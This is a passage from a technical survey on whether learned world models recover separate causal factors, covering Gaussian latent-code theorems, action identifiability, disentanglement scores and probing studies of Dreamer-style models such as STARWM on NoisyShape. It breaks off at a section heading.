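$$\min_h\ \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

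Each number in the code has variance 1, so its average squared change between two views is 2 minus twice the correlation between its values in those views. Minimising the loss therefore selects the features that are most correlated between views.

Curved features are less stable than linear ones. The rule above gives $\mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 (z^2 - 1)$, so the feature $z^2 - 1$ has correlation $\rho^2$, not $\rho$. The product of position and brightness also has correlation $\rho^2$, because each factor contributes one $\rho$. In general a distortion of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$, once its lower-degree parts have been subtracted. For $\rho = 0.9$:

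| Feature in the code | Degree | Correlation between views | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $(x+\ell)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| $x\,\ell$ | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $(x^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| $(x^3-3x)/\sqrt6$ | 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Every number in the code is a weighted sum of such features. Features of different degree are uncorrelated across views, so the correlation of a weighted sum is a weighted average of 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. Only a purely linear feature reaches 0.90. The Gaussian constraint also requires the numbers in the code to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, so $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked the argument in the proof language Lean, assuming some standard background results.

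The loss therefore penalises a code that multiplies position by brightness, but not one that adds them. It rules out the kind of curved mixture that caused the error in the dim-light example, where the effect of a push depended on the lamp. The 45-degree rotation, however, has exactly the same loss as the separated state. Klindt and colleagues motivate their work with the failures of codes that mix an object's position with its colour, yet their guarantee allows position and colour to share every coordinate. A linear probe, which reads out a variable as a weighted sum of the code's numbers, recovers both perfectly whether they are mixed this way or separated. Perfect linear probe scores are therefore no evidence that different parts of a state carry different factors.

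Real training stops short of the minimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$ and the covariance of the code differs from the identity matrix by $\varepsilon$, the mean squared distance between the code and some rotation of the true variables is at most

$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$, $D$ is about 5.6 times $\delta$. At $\rho = 0.99$ it is about 50 times $\delta$, because linear and curved features have nearly the same loss when the scene barely changes. Neighbouring frames of a video are often that similar, so a low loss on them does little to guarantee that the features are linear.

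Klindt and colleagues recovered the variables almost exactly in simulations that met the assumptions. They scrambled up to 2,048 Gaussian variables with a nonlinear network and trained an encoder with a matching architecture. A linear readout of the code explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the true variables, compared with 73 to 78% for a linear readout of the scrambled data. With 4,096 variables, they had to raise the batch size from 256 to 1,024 to get the same result.

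### What the world has to look like

The rule that every variable changes at the same speed matters because an encoder may otherwise store a function of a slow variable instead of a faster one. Suppose the lamp's brightness has a correlation of 0.95 between frames and the faster-moving block's position has 0.8. The square of the brightness then has a correlation of about 0.90, higher than the block's. A code of two numbers that only have to be uncorrelated and equally spread does best by storing the brightness and its square and leaving out the block. In a simulation by Klindt and colleagues, the encoder learned the quadratic function of the slow variable in place of the fast variable. To avoid this, the smallest correlation must exceed the square of the largest. A robot's surroundings could easily break this condition, since lights and backgrounds often change more slowly than the objects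 the robot moves.

The guarantee of linear recovery also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Klindt and colleagues prove that among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only those with Gaussian variables have it. For other distributions, the most predictable feature of a variable still either always rises or always falls as the variable increases, so it preserves the order of the values but not their spacing. Take a block that drifts at random between two walls, at 0 and 1, and spends equal time everywhere. Its most predictable feature is $\cos(\pi x)$. Moving the block from 0.1 to 0.2 changes this feature by 0.14, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.5 changes it by 0.31. A planner that measures distance in the code will therefore treat equal pushes as unequal.

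A Gaussian distribution is not enough for the proof to apply, because a variable can have one and still change over time in a way the proof does not cover, such as flipping its sign whenever it is close to zero. In simulations, recovery worsened gradually as variables departed from the assumption. It was best for Gaussian variables, but with SIGReg it stayed high for a broad range of similar distributions.

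The most telling test uses images of Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint whose two angles are the hidden state. Klindt and colleagues trained the same type of encoder on 100,000 image pairs from each of two sources. For the first, they drew the angles from a Gaussian and changed them by the assumed rule. The second came from recordings of a trained policy moving the arm towards goals, rendered again with the target in a fixed place. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear readout explains. It is 1 for a perfect readout, 0 for one no better than predicting the average, and negative for one that is worse.

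With Gaussian pairs, $R^2$ reached 0.95. With the policy's recordings, it depended on how far apart the two frames were. For neighbouring frames, the readout's $R^2$ was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist. The best results, 0.80 and 0.78, came from frames eight steps apart. In the reverse direction, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the code. The arm was the same in both conditions, and only the way the data sampled its positions differed.

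This comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the recordings violated several assumptions at once. The policy favoured certain wrist positions, the joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder often turned past the point where its angle wraps around. Every encoder was also tested on images from the Gaussian condition, so the encoders trained on the recordings faced a distribution shift, which may explain some of their shortfall. Even so, world models for robots usually learn from recordings of purposeful behaviour, so the poorer result is closer to ordinary practice. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting pretraining data with exploration that resembles a random walk.

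They also tested whether recovering the state helps with planning. They drew a straight line between the codes of a start image and a goal image, and followed the arm positions along it. Over 30 random pairs, the Gaussian-trained encoder's paths were statistically indistinguishable from those planned with the true angles, while the encoder trained on the recordings produced longer paths.

### When the model also has to learn actions

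Zhang and colleagues add actions and a network that predicts their effects, both of which LeJEPA's theorem leaves out. In their setting, the state changes according to $z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ give the effects of the current state and action, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The learner trains an encoder that produces Gaussian codes and a predictor that receives the code and the action. They show that two quantities, called margins, must both be positive.

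The representation margin governs whether the learner finds the state. Let $R$ be the covariance of $A z_t + B a_t$, the part of the next state that the model could predict in principle. The margin is

$$\gamma_{\text{rep}} = \lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues, the shares of variance that are predictable in the least and most predictable directions. When it is positive, even the least predictable true variable is more predictable than any curved feature, and the best code is again a rotation of the state. In a world without actions this reduces to the condition on speeds given above.

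Their proof allows the predictor to be any continuous function, a case that Klindt and colleagues had left unproved. An expressive predictor could in principle compensate for a distortion of the code, and Klindt and colleagues had only an experiment suggesting that it does not. In that experiment, with eight hidden variables, $R^2$ was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a neural network predictor.

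These theorems depend heavily on noise. If $\xi_t$ is zero, the whole next state is predictable, every eigenvalue of $R$ is 1, and the margin is zero. The state can then be relabelled as freely as before. For example, rotating each state about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the Gaussian distribution intact, and a flexible predictor will forecast the resulting spiral code without error. These results therefore do not rule out curved mixtures in a simulator with no random disturbances.

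Zhang and colleagues varied the margin in simulations with two hidden variables and four formulas for turning them into observations. Errors in the state and in its predicted changes fell smoothly as the margin grew from negative to positive. A positive margin is thus sufficient for recovery but is not a sharp boundary. The simulations were small and did not use images.

The action margin governs whether the learner finds out what actions do. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the action given the state, so it measures how much the recorded action still varies, in its least varied direction, once the state is fixed. Take one variable with the true rule $z' = 0.5z + a$, and suppose the recorded actions always followed $a = -0.3z$. In the recordings the next state is then always $0.2z$. The rule $z' = 0.2z$ fits them perfectly and implies that actions do nothing. So does any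 rule $z' = \alpha z + \beta a$ with $\alpha - 0.3\beta = 0.2$:

| Rule | Prediction at $z=1$ for the recorded action, $a=-0.3$ | Prediction at $z=1$ for a new action, $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z' = 0.5z + a$ (true) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| $z' = 0.2z$ (actions do nothing) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $z' = 0.8z + 2a$ (actions count double) | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The state in this example is a single number, which the learner may know exactly, so there is nothing to entangle. In the general notation, with actions $a = Kz$, the recordings determine only the sum $A + BK$, not $A$ and $BK$ separately.

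A little variation in the actions is enough to give the true rule a lower error than any other. Let $a = -0.3z + e$, where $e$ has variance 0.01, with process noise that keeps the variance of $z$ at 1. The true rule then has a mean squared error of 0.95, and the false rule, in which actions have no effect, has an error of 0.96, only about 1% higher. If the actions instead vary around the same average with variance 1, the false rule's extra error rises from 0.01 to 1. This is the hundredfold amplification that Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives for $\sigma = 0.1$.

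The models Zhang and colleagues trained showed the same ambiguity, and they made smaller errors on unfamiliar actions as $\sigma$ increased. When the state fully determined the action, the estimates of $A$ and $B$ from the trained predictor were individually wrong, and a planner choosing among 210 candidate action sequences misjudged which end points it could reach.

### Pinning down single factors

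Neither theorem removes the final rotation. To remove it, the learner needs information that distinguishes the factors, such as a known intervention or a change of conditions.

Suppose the block's position $x$ has variance 1 in every recording, and the lamp's brightness $\ell$ has variance 1 in some recordings and 9 in others. The rotated coordinates $u = (x+\ell)/\sqrt2$ and $v = (x-\ell)/\sqrt2$ are uncorrelated in the first group. In the second, their covariance is $(1-9)/2 = -4$ and their correlation is −0.8. An objective that requires independent coordinates within each group therefore rules out the rotated state but allows $(x, \ell)$. This method needs labels for which group each recording belongs to, and position and brightness must be independent in both groups.

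Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, give a general form of this argument. Suppose that side information, such as a recording condition or a control signal, alters the variables' distributions in enough different ways, and that each variable evolves independently of the others given the past. A contrastive method then recovers every variable up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each. They apply the method on top of a frozen video generator. They warn that it may return blocks or mixtures of factors when the assumptions hold only approximately, and their near-perfect recovery scores in physical and robotic simulations are for blocks.

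Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, study agents that move between tasks. They add a small vector, the change factor, to the world model to represent what differs between tasks, such as the background colour of a game. Under similar independence conditions, each latent variable is identifiable. If the dynamics are also linear and additive, each component of the change factor is identifiable too.

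Interventions work similarly. If someone switches the lamp and touches nothing else, only one number in a separated state should change. CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) learns from sequences in which the experimenter knows which factors the interventions targeted. According to the summary in *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024), the method assumes independent noise and recovers each factor up to its "minimal causal variables", roughly the part of the factor that the interventions affect.

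Zhang and Xie rely on inputs rather than noise. The experimenter can set these inputs freely, and they act directly on only a few variables. For linear systems with one input, Zhang and Xie prove that the state can be recovered up to a single scale factor if the dynamics satisfy some mild conditions and the learner uses a standard form from control theory, in which the input enters at one end of a chain of variables. The modeller chooses that form, so even a uniquely recovered state can have coordinates that combine physical factors. For an object pushed by a force, the coordinates are its mass times its current position and its mass times its position one step later, and the later position depends on both the current position and the velocity.

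### Does a policy need separate factors?

Such methods achieve separation by making assumptions that may not hold, and an agent may not need that separation. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* that it does not, because an optimal policy needs the true state only up to an invertible map. If $\pi$ is the best policy for the state $s$ and the learned state is $\tilde s = m(s)$, then $\pi(m^{-1}(\tilde s))$ chooses the same actions. They also consider it unrealistic to assume, as IFactor and some other earlier methods do, that the state divides into independent groups of variables.

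Their alternative still separates the state from noise. The learner splits each observation into an estimated state and estimated noise, and three conditions have to hold:

- The estimated state and the action predict the next estimated state, while the noise evolves by itself.
- The estimated state determines the reward.
- Any two different true states have different values under at least one policy, so the true state contains nothing superfluous. Cao and colleagues suggest enforcing this for the learned state by limiting its size.

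Under these conditions the learned state is an invertible function of the true one. If one learned state stood for two true states, it would need two different values under some policy, but a policy gives each state only one value. A further result allows the noise to depend on the state, as glare on a block depends on where the block is, as long as the noise does not help predict the next state once the current one is known.

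In the block scene, the learned state $(x+g,\ x-g)$, where $g$ is the gripper's position, satisfies the conditions even though it is entangled. The state $(x+\ell,\ x-\ell,\ g)$ does not, because it gives different codes to two scenes that differ only in the lamp and have the same value under every policy. Cao and colleagues object to splitting the state into individual factors, but they agree that irrelevant content should be removed.

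The objection is correct for the environment in which the agent trained, but weaker for any other. The proof's conditions determine the learned state only where the training data lie. If the lamp changes, the proof does not guarantee that the encoder still computes $m(s)$, but the same is true of an encoder whose coordinates are separate. The reward also determines what counts as noise, so a new task can make the lamp part of the state.

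A separated state can be easier to correct when the physics changes. If wax on the table doubles the effect of a push, a separated state needs one new coefficient, for the block's position. If a rotation has spread the position over 20 coordinates, the push has 20 coefficients to correct. They all change in proportion, so there is only one unknown, but the learner first has to discover the direction in which they change. Yang and colleagues assume that environments usually differ in a few factors, and they adapt by re-estimating a few parameters. How much data this saves in a trained network has to be measured, because an identifiability proof doesn't establish it.

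### What staying robust requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many distribution shifts. The shifts they consider are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by setting it to a value, moving it by a fixed amount or hiding it from the agent. An agent's regret is how much less reward it gets on average than the best possible policy.

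They prove that knowing the optimal policy under every such mixture is enough to reconstruct the causal model of all the variables that influence the reward, meaning which variable affects which and with what probabilities. This holds for all but exceptional, finely tuned environments and requires that the best policy depends on the conditions.

The reconstruction works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot has to guess whether a sealed block is heavy or light, and 80% of the blocks are heavy. If a share $q$ of the blocks is replaced with light ones, "heavy" remains the better guess while $0.8(1-q)$ exceeds one half, so an optimal robot switches its guess at $q = 0.375$. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the original share of heavy blocks, $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$, without opening any. With several variables, the switching points under different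 mixtures also show which variables affect which.

For an agent that is good but not optimal, Richens and Everitt recover an approximate causal model that may lack weak causal links. When the regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these shifts.

The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. A model that still works with a new lamp and a few new block colours falls far short of this. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, so it applies to guessing a block's weight but not to pushing the block. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions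 do change their surroundings, which is the case that matters for world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar theorem for agents that can pursue many goals, and notes that an agent can be optimal for the immediate next step without learning the transition probabilities.

The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it does not require the agent to store its causal knowledge in separate coordinates. An agent whose latent state is the 45-degree rotation of position and brightness could make the same choices as one with a separated state, and an observer would reconstruct the same causal model from both. The agent might even use a different network for each shift. An agent that adapts this widely must have information about causes and effects, but it can store that information in any form its policy can read.

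## Probing the latent states of Dreamer-style models

None of these proofs show how an ordinary trained network arranges its latent state, so researchers have to examine trained models. They usually use a probe, a small predictor trained to read a known variable, such as an object's position, from a frozen latent state. If the probe succeeds on data it has not seen, the state contains the variable in some form.

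*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for a Dreamer-style model. It introduces NoisyShape, a simulated environment in which it is clear in advance what a good latent state should contain.

### The NoisyShape environment

Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a circle, triangle, square or pentagon in one of three sizes and one of four colours. Two of the agent's four actions move the colour forward or back through a cycle. The other two make the shape grow or shrink, and growing a large shape turns it into a small version of the next one, so shape and size together form a cycle of 12 states. These changes are all predictable from the actions.

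The object's position changes at random at every step, as does the background, which is drawn from a pool of 6,208 video frames. The object covers between 1% and 21% of the image. The reward is random noise, so it carries no information about which features matter. A state that kept only what helps predict the future would hold the object's colour, shape and size, and leave out its position and the background.

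Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in this environment and in easier variants, froze it, and recorded its RSSM state while the agent acted at random. Their probe was a three-layer network that read all 1,536 numbers of the state, 512 from the memory and 1,024 from the code. They applied it once just after the model had encoded an image, and again after a rollout of 15 steps, during which the model received actions but no images. Guessing gives 25% for colour and shape and 33% for size. These are the averages over three training runs:

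| Variant | Shape, at encoding | Shape, after 15 steps | Size, after 15 steps | Position error, at encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, plain background | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Random position, plain background | 99.9% | 67.6% | 92.5% | 0.002 |
| Random position, random video frames (NoisyShape) | 69.4% | 29.0% | 87.5% | 0.006 |
| Random position, video frames in order | 78.0% | 27.0% | 81.3% | 0.005 |

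The first row shows that the RSSM can do the task when nothing irrelevant varies. When the position is random, the encoder still records the shape almost perfectly, but the rollout loses it in about a third of cases. With video backgrounds, the encoder misses the shape in three images out of ten, and after 15 steps the probe does little better than guessing.

The state still contains the position, which is useless for prediction. The position error is a mean squared distance, with the image width set to 1. An error of 0.006 corresponds to about 5 pixels, whereas always guessing the centre would be off by about 17. In another variant, the background switched at random among 20 frames, and a probe identified the current frame from DreamerV3's state 82% of the time, against 5% for guessing.

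Colour survived much better than shape. Under video backgrounds, the probe still identified it with about 94% accuracy or more after 15 steps. This fits the pixel-area argument, because a change of colour alters every pixel of the object, while a circle and a pentagon of the same radius differ only near the edge. In a variant with two objects, the probe identified the smaller object's shape only 40% of the time at encoding, which also fits the argument. However, all these results come from an RSSM with 512 recurrent units, and a larger one might have retained the shape as well.

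Dropping the decoder did not help. R2-Dreamer replaces reconstruction with an objective that reduces redundancy in the code. Between encoding and step 15, its shape accuracy fell from 38% to 25% and its size accuracy from 75% to 33%, though it still encoded position roughly. Iso-Dream++, which divides the RSSM into controllable and uncontrollable branches, also lost relevant attributes. DenoisedMDP could not run because it needs a reward to divide the state.

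### The STARWM remedy

STARWM keeps DreamerV3's RSSM and its method of policy learning, and changes only the encoder and decoder.

1. The encoder turns the image into an 8 by 8 grid of feature vectors. The model compares each of four learned query vectors with all 64 cells and converts the match scores into weights that sum to 1. Each query thus picks out a region of the image.
2. Two losses train these weights. The inverse-dynamics loss, applied here to the attended features, is low only if the weights fall on something the action changed. The contrastive loss makes the attended features of neighbouring frames similar and those of unrelated frames different.
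3. The RSSM receives the weighted sums of the features, together with their grid coordinates. From here on the model uses a copy of the weights that passes no gradient back, so neither the pixel loss nor the RSSM's own loss can move the attention.
4. A decoder with two streams rebuilds the image. The first stream computes features $\hat F^{\text{fg}}$ from the RSSM state and paints them onto the attended cells. The second compresses the whole image into a separate code of 128 numbers and computes background features $\hat F^{\text{bg}}$ from it. If $M$ is the total attention on each cell, capped at 1, the decoder combines them as
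$$\hat F = M \odot \hat F^{\text{fg}} + (1-M) \odot \hat F^{\text{bg}}.$$
5. The second code never enters the RSSM, and the model discards it during rollouts.

In STARWM, background errors mostly train the second code and have little effect on the RSSM state. On NoisyShape, a probe of that state identified the shape with 99.9% accuracy at encoding and 99.6% after 15 steps, while the position error rose to 0.066, close to the 0.071 expected from guessing. STARWM can store position when it is useful, since the error fell to 0.0008 when the shape moved at constant speed and bounced off the edges.

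The parts can also be exchanged between images. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues decoded composites that took the background code from one image and the object's content from another. The object appeared on the new background, at the place given by whichever attention map they used. This is direct evidence that three groups of information are separate in STARWM, although the design builds that separation in, and colour, shape and size still share one RSSM state. (Jha and colleagues apply a background-swap test to their own model, which a later section covers.)

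### What the ablations and control tasks add

To find out which part does the work, the team added the parts to DreamerV3 separately:

| Model on NoisyShape | Shape, at encoding | Shape, after 15 steps | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 69.4% | 29.0% | 0.006 |
| + two decoder streams | 40.0% | 25.0% | 0.068 |
| + dynamics losses | 66.8% | 26.7% | 0.007 |
| + streams and losses | 43.7% | 25.3% | 0.059 |
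| + attention | 93.0% | 56.2% | 0.060 |
| STARWM (all three) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.066 |

With two decoder streams alone, the state lost the random position but also more of the shape, so removing irrelevant content does not by itself help the state keep relevant content. The background stream probably learned to draw the whole image, including the object. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues credit the two-stream decoder with filtering out position, but attention alone raised the position error almost as much.

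Blocking the gradients made no difference on NoisyShape, where every arrangement tested kept the shape. It mattered a great deal on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with returns of up to 1,000, once video replaced the backgrounds. On Walker Walk with random frames, STARWM's return fell from 873 to 181 when all gradients could reach the attention, and to 135 when the attention learned only from the RSSM's gradients.

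The averages below are over six tasks. STARWM-R is a version that also trains the attention to predict reward.

| Method | Plain background | Random video frames | Video in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 826 | 247 | 165 |
| R2-Dreamer | – | 140 | 574 |
| Iso-Dream++ | – | 105 | 55 |
| DenoisedMDP | – | 109 | 96 |
| STARWM | 794 | 472 | 437 |
| STARWM-R | – | 542 | 538 |

Each agent was trained and tested with the same kind of background, so the returns in the table show how much irrelevant content lowers performance, not how robust the agents are to distribution shift.

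Losses based on controllability can, however, miss relevant things that the agent does not control. In Ball-in-Cup, the agent moves the cup and the ball follows passively. With random frames, the default STARWM scored 98 and STARWM-R scored 303. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a disc that never moves. With the video playing in order, STARWM scored 391 and DreamerV3 scored 881. DreamerV3 tends to store everything, which helps when the relevant object neither moves nor responds to actions.

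### Measuring the mixing itself

NoisyShape gives good evidence of misallocated capacity and irrelevant content in DreamerV3, but only indirect evidence of mixing. The probe reads the whole state at once and can combine its values nonlinearly, so it could score equally well on a state with a separate block for shape and on a scrambled version of that state. A state with a separate block for every factor could also lose the shape if training gave the shape block too little capacity.

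Linear probes also cannot distinguish a disentangled code from one that mixes the factors by rotation, as *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* showed. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) nevertheless uses linear probes to test "disentanglement quality".

Disentanglement scores look at the coordinates one by one. The best known is DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018 and which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a predictor of each of the $K$ factors from the latent state and records how much coordinate $i$ contributes to predicting factor $j$, a number $R_{ij} \ge 0$. The disentanglement part is then

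$$P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad D = \sum_i \rho_i D_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the coordinate's share of all the importance. A coordinate that helps predict only one factor has $D_i = 1$, and one that helps equally with all of them has $D_i = 0$. For the block's position $x$ and the lamp's brightness $\ell$, the separated state $(x, \ell)$ scores 1. The 45-degree rotation scores 0, because a linear predictor needs both coordinates equally for both factors.

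For each factor, the mutual information gap is the difference between the amounts of information carried by the two coordinates most informative about it, divided by the factor's entropy. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) computes it by sorting each coordinate's values into 20 bins. In the rotated state, if $x$ and $\ell$ are independent standard Gaussians, each coordinate carries half a bit of information about the position, so the gap is zero.

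The gap also penalises duplication. The state $(x, x, \ell)$ mixes no factors and has $D = 1$, but the gap for $x$ is zero because two coordinates are equally informative about $x$. Duplication is a failure of compactness, so the disentanglement part of DCI measures mixing better.

There appears to be no published DCI score or mutual information gap for the states of an RSSM. The nearest work is on other kinds of model:

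- Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, adapted DCI to sequences and used it to compare six methods, among them sequential autoencoders and models based on Koopman operators.
- *GDLAM* (2026) reports modularity, DCI and the gap for a model that infers action-like codes from video.
- *Dream to Adapt* (2023) computes an older disentanglement score on the vector that tells an agent which task it faces.

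There is still no direct measurement of whether trained Dreamer-style models mix causal factors. NoisyShape would be convenient for this, since it has labels for every factor and random actions make the factors vary almost independently. The measurement would first require choosing a predictor. Eastwood and Williams used lasso regression or random forests, whereas *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) uses linear regression and measures a coordinate's importance by how much performance drops when its values are shuffled. An RSSM also has no obvious unit to score. Its code consists of 32 variables with 32 classes each, so a whole variable may be a more sensible unit than a single number, but the 512 numbers of the memory have no such grouping.

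### Readable variables that a model does not use

Probe results can also be misleading about how a model uses a variable. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an $R^2$ of 1.00. They then replaced the energy component of one state with that of another and ran the network one step forward. The prediction hardly changed, and its correlation with the change in energy was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same frozen features to predict how high the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97.

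The second result is less surprising than the first, since the new output was trained on something equivalent to energy. The test also edits only one direction, so a network that stores energy in several places could look as if it doesn't use energy. But the first result is enough to show that a network may not use a quantity that a probe can read from it. This distinction also matters for distribution shift, because among models that all encoded the relevant quantity with an $R^2$ of 1.00, the measure of use correlated at 0.97 with accuracy out of distribution, which the probe could not predict at all. These were physics networks, not Dreamer-style models.

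Editing the latent state is a stronger test than reading it. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, one a transformer over image tokens and the other a diffusion model. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores, and shifting the hidden state along the probes' directions changed the predictions to match, so these models probably do use the variables. The effect of an edit on the next prediction may still fade over a rollout. According to *Compact but Moving* (2026), Liu and Chen found that in a small recurrent world model with two objects, one edit restricted to four dimensions could redirect an object's velocity for the next 12 steps. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that such edits should leave unrelated information intact,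 which in effect tests whether the state keeps variables separate.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that controllers could earn high rewards even when their models' latent rollouts were poor. They tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2 (which learns from reward without reconstructing images) on three simple control tasks. Probes generally recovered positions well and velocities less well, especially in models trained on images. They also compared each latent rollout with the states that the encoder computed from the real observations. On CartPole, DreamerV3's rollouts explained 64% of the variance in those states after ten steps when it learned from images, and 95% when it received the true physical state. When they planned with TD-MPC2's dynamics alone, without its reward, value and policy networks, the image-trained models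 failed on two of the three tasks.

One of their experiments comes close to testing the effect of mixing. They passed CartPole's true state through a fixed, invertible, nonlinear scrambling before giving it to LeWorldModel. The model solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it but failed with two, although the input held the same information each time. The probe's error for position rose only from about 0.5% with one layer to just over 1.5% with two. The scrambling was in the input rather than the latent state, and the environment did not change between training and testing, so the result is evidence that nonlinear mixtures make dynamics harder to learn, but only weak evidence about distribution shift.

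High probe scores may also reflect the data more than the model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes counting a variable as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read it from the raw input. By that standard, reading the position of a shape on a white background is a weak result. The loss of shape information is a stronger result because the image contained that information.

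### Comparing a latent with non-action controls

Recordings offer another easy way to score well. If an expert always pushes the block towards the square, the time since the start of the episode predicts the next push fairly well. A latent variable that encodes only the time would then seem to represent actions. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed the Latent Action Support Ratio, or LASR, to catch this. It applies to latent-action models, which infer action-like codes from unlabelled video. They train three predictors of the same type to predict the recorded action, or the resulting change in the robot's state. One receives only the current state $S$, another receives $S$ and the latent code, and the last receives $S$ and a control variable, either the progress through the episode or its identity. With $E$ for the error on held-out episodes,

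$$\text{LASR} = \frac{E_{\text{latent}}}{\min(E_{\text{state}},\ E_{\text{control}})}.$$

An LASR below 1 means that the latent code gives a lower error than both alternatives. If the errors are 1.00 for the state alone, 0.90 with the control and 0.95 with the latent code, the code improves on the state alone by 5% but fails because its LASR is 1.06.

On 49 recorded demonstrations with the ALOHA robot, the true action had an LASR close to 0, as it should. Of five published models, DiLA (0.75), LaWAM (0.89) and LAPA (0.92) passed on average, while UniVLA (1.01) and MVP-LAM (1.10) did not. In a second test on simulated tasks, the ranking by LASR matched how often the codes led to the correct physical outcome one step later. Zhou and colleagues caution that a low score does not prove that a code represents the action as a cause.

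None of the five models is an RSSM. An RSSM receives the actions as input, so it does not need to infer them. The comparison with controls would still be useful for Dreamer-style models, for example, to check whether a state predicts the block's movement any better than the lighting does. The comparison would not detect mixing, because the linear predictor takes the whole code as input.

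## Experiments with a false correlation planted in the data

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reports an early experiment on false correlations. The researchers trained a policy to play Pong by copying an expert, and displayed the expert's previous action in the training images. The policy fitted held-out recordings better than one trained without the displayed action, but it played worse.

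Planting a false correlation in the training data makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. An experimenter who builds the environment knows which variables cause what, and can make a nuisance variable correlate with the outcome in training and then reverse that correlation for the test. If nothing else changes and the error rises, the model relied on the nuisance variable.

In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) built eight driving and robot-arm tasks in which a correlation held during training and broke at test time. In one, traffic was heavy by day and light at night during training. A standard reinforcement learning agent kept between 8% and 81% of its original reward, depending on the task. The agent read a short list of state variables instead of images, so these losses did not come from an encoder that had mixed the factors. Dynamics models with known variables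 have the same weakness. In *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), random values replaced the distractor variables at test time, and the 20-step prediction error rose far more for the model that had learned more false dependencies.

### Four objects on a ring

In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) tested latent world models on data with a planted false correlation. Their synthetic world has four objects on a ring and three nuisance variables. Each of the seven has its own vector of 16 numbers, called a slot, so the state is disentangled by construction.

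An action is a push at a contact point and does not specify the target object. The contact point is 18% of the way from the target to the next object on the ring, plus noise. Only the target moves in the first step, and the motion spreads along the ring over the next two. A hidden variable sets the nuisances and biases the choice of action, so nuisances and actions have a correlation of 0.95 in the training data, which is reversed in the test data.

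Some of the models send the action to all the slots. Others use an action mask, seven weights that sum to 1 and determine which slot the action enters, and then pass the action's effect on to other slots. A sparsity term pushes the mask to select a single slot. It did, but the selected slot was a nuisance in all 2,000 test cases. Even when Resani and Shi ranked only the four objects, the mask picked the right one 24.3% of the time, about as often as a random guess.

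Prediction error did not reveal this kind of fault. The model with the lowest error sends the action to every slot, so nothing in it represents where the action enters.

The failure also depends on how hard the world is. Resani and Shi first built a version with three objects and one nuisance. Every model with a mask found the right object in it, and they dropped this version because they could not use it to tell their methods apart.

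### Push-T with noisy readings

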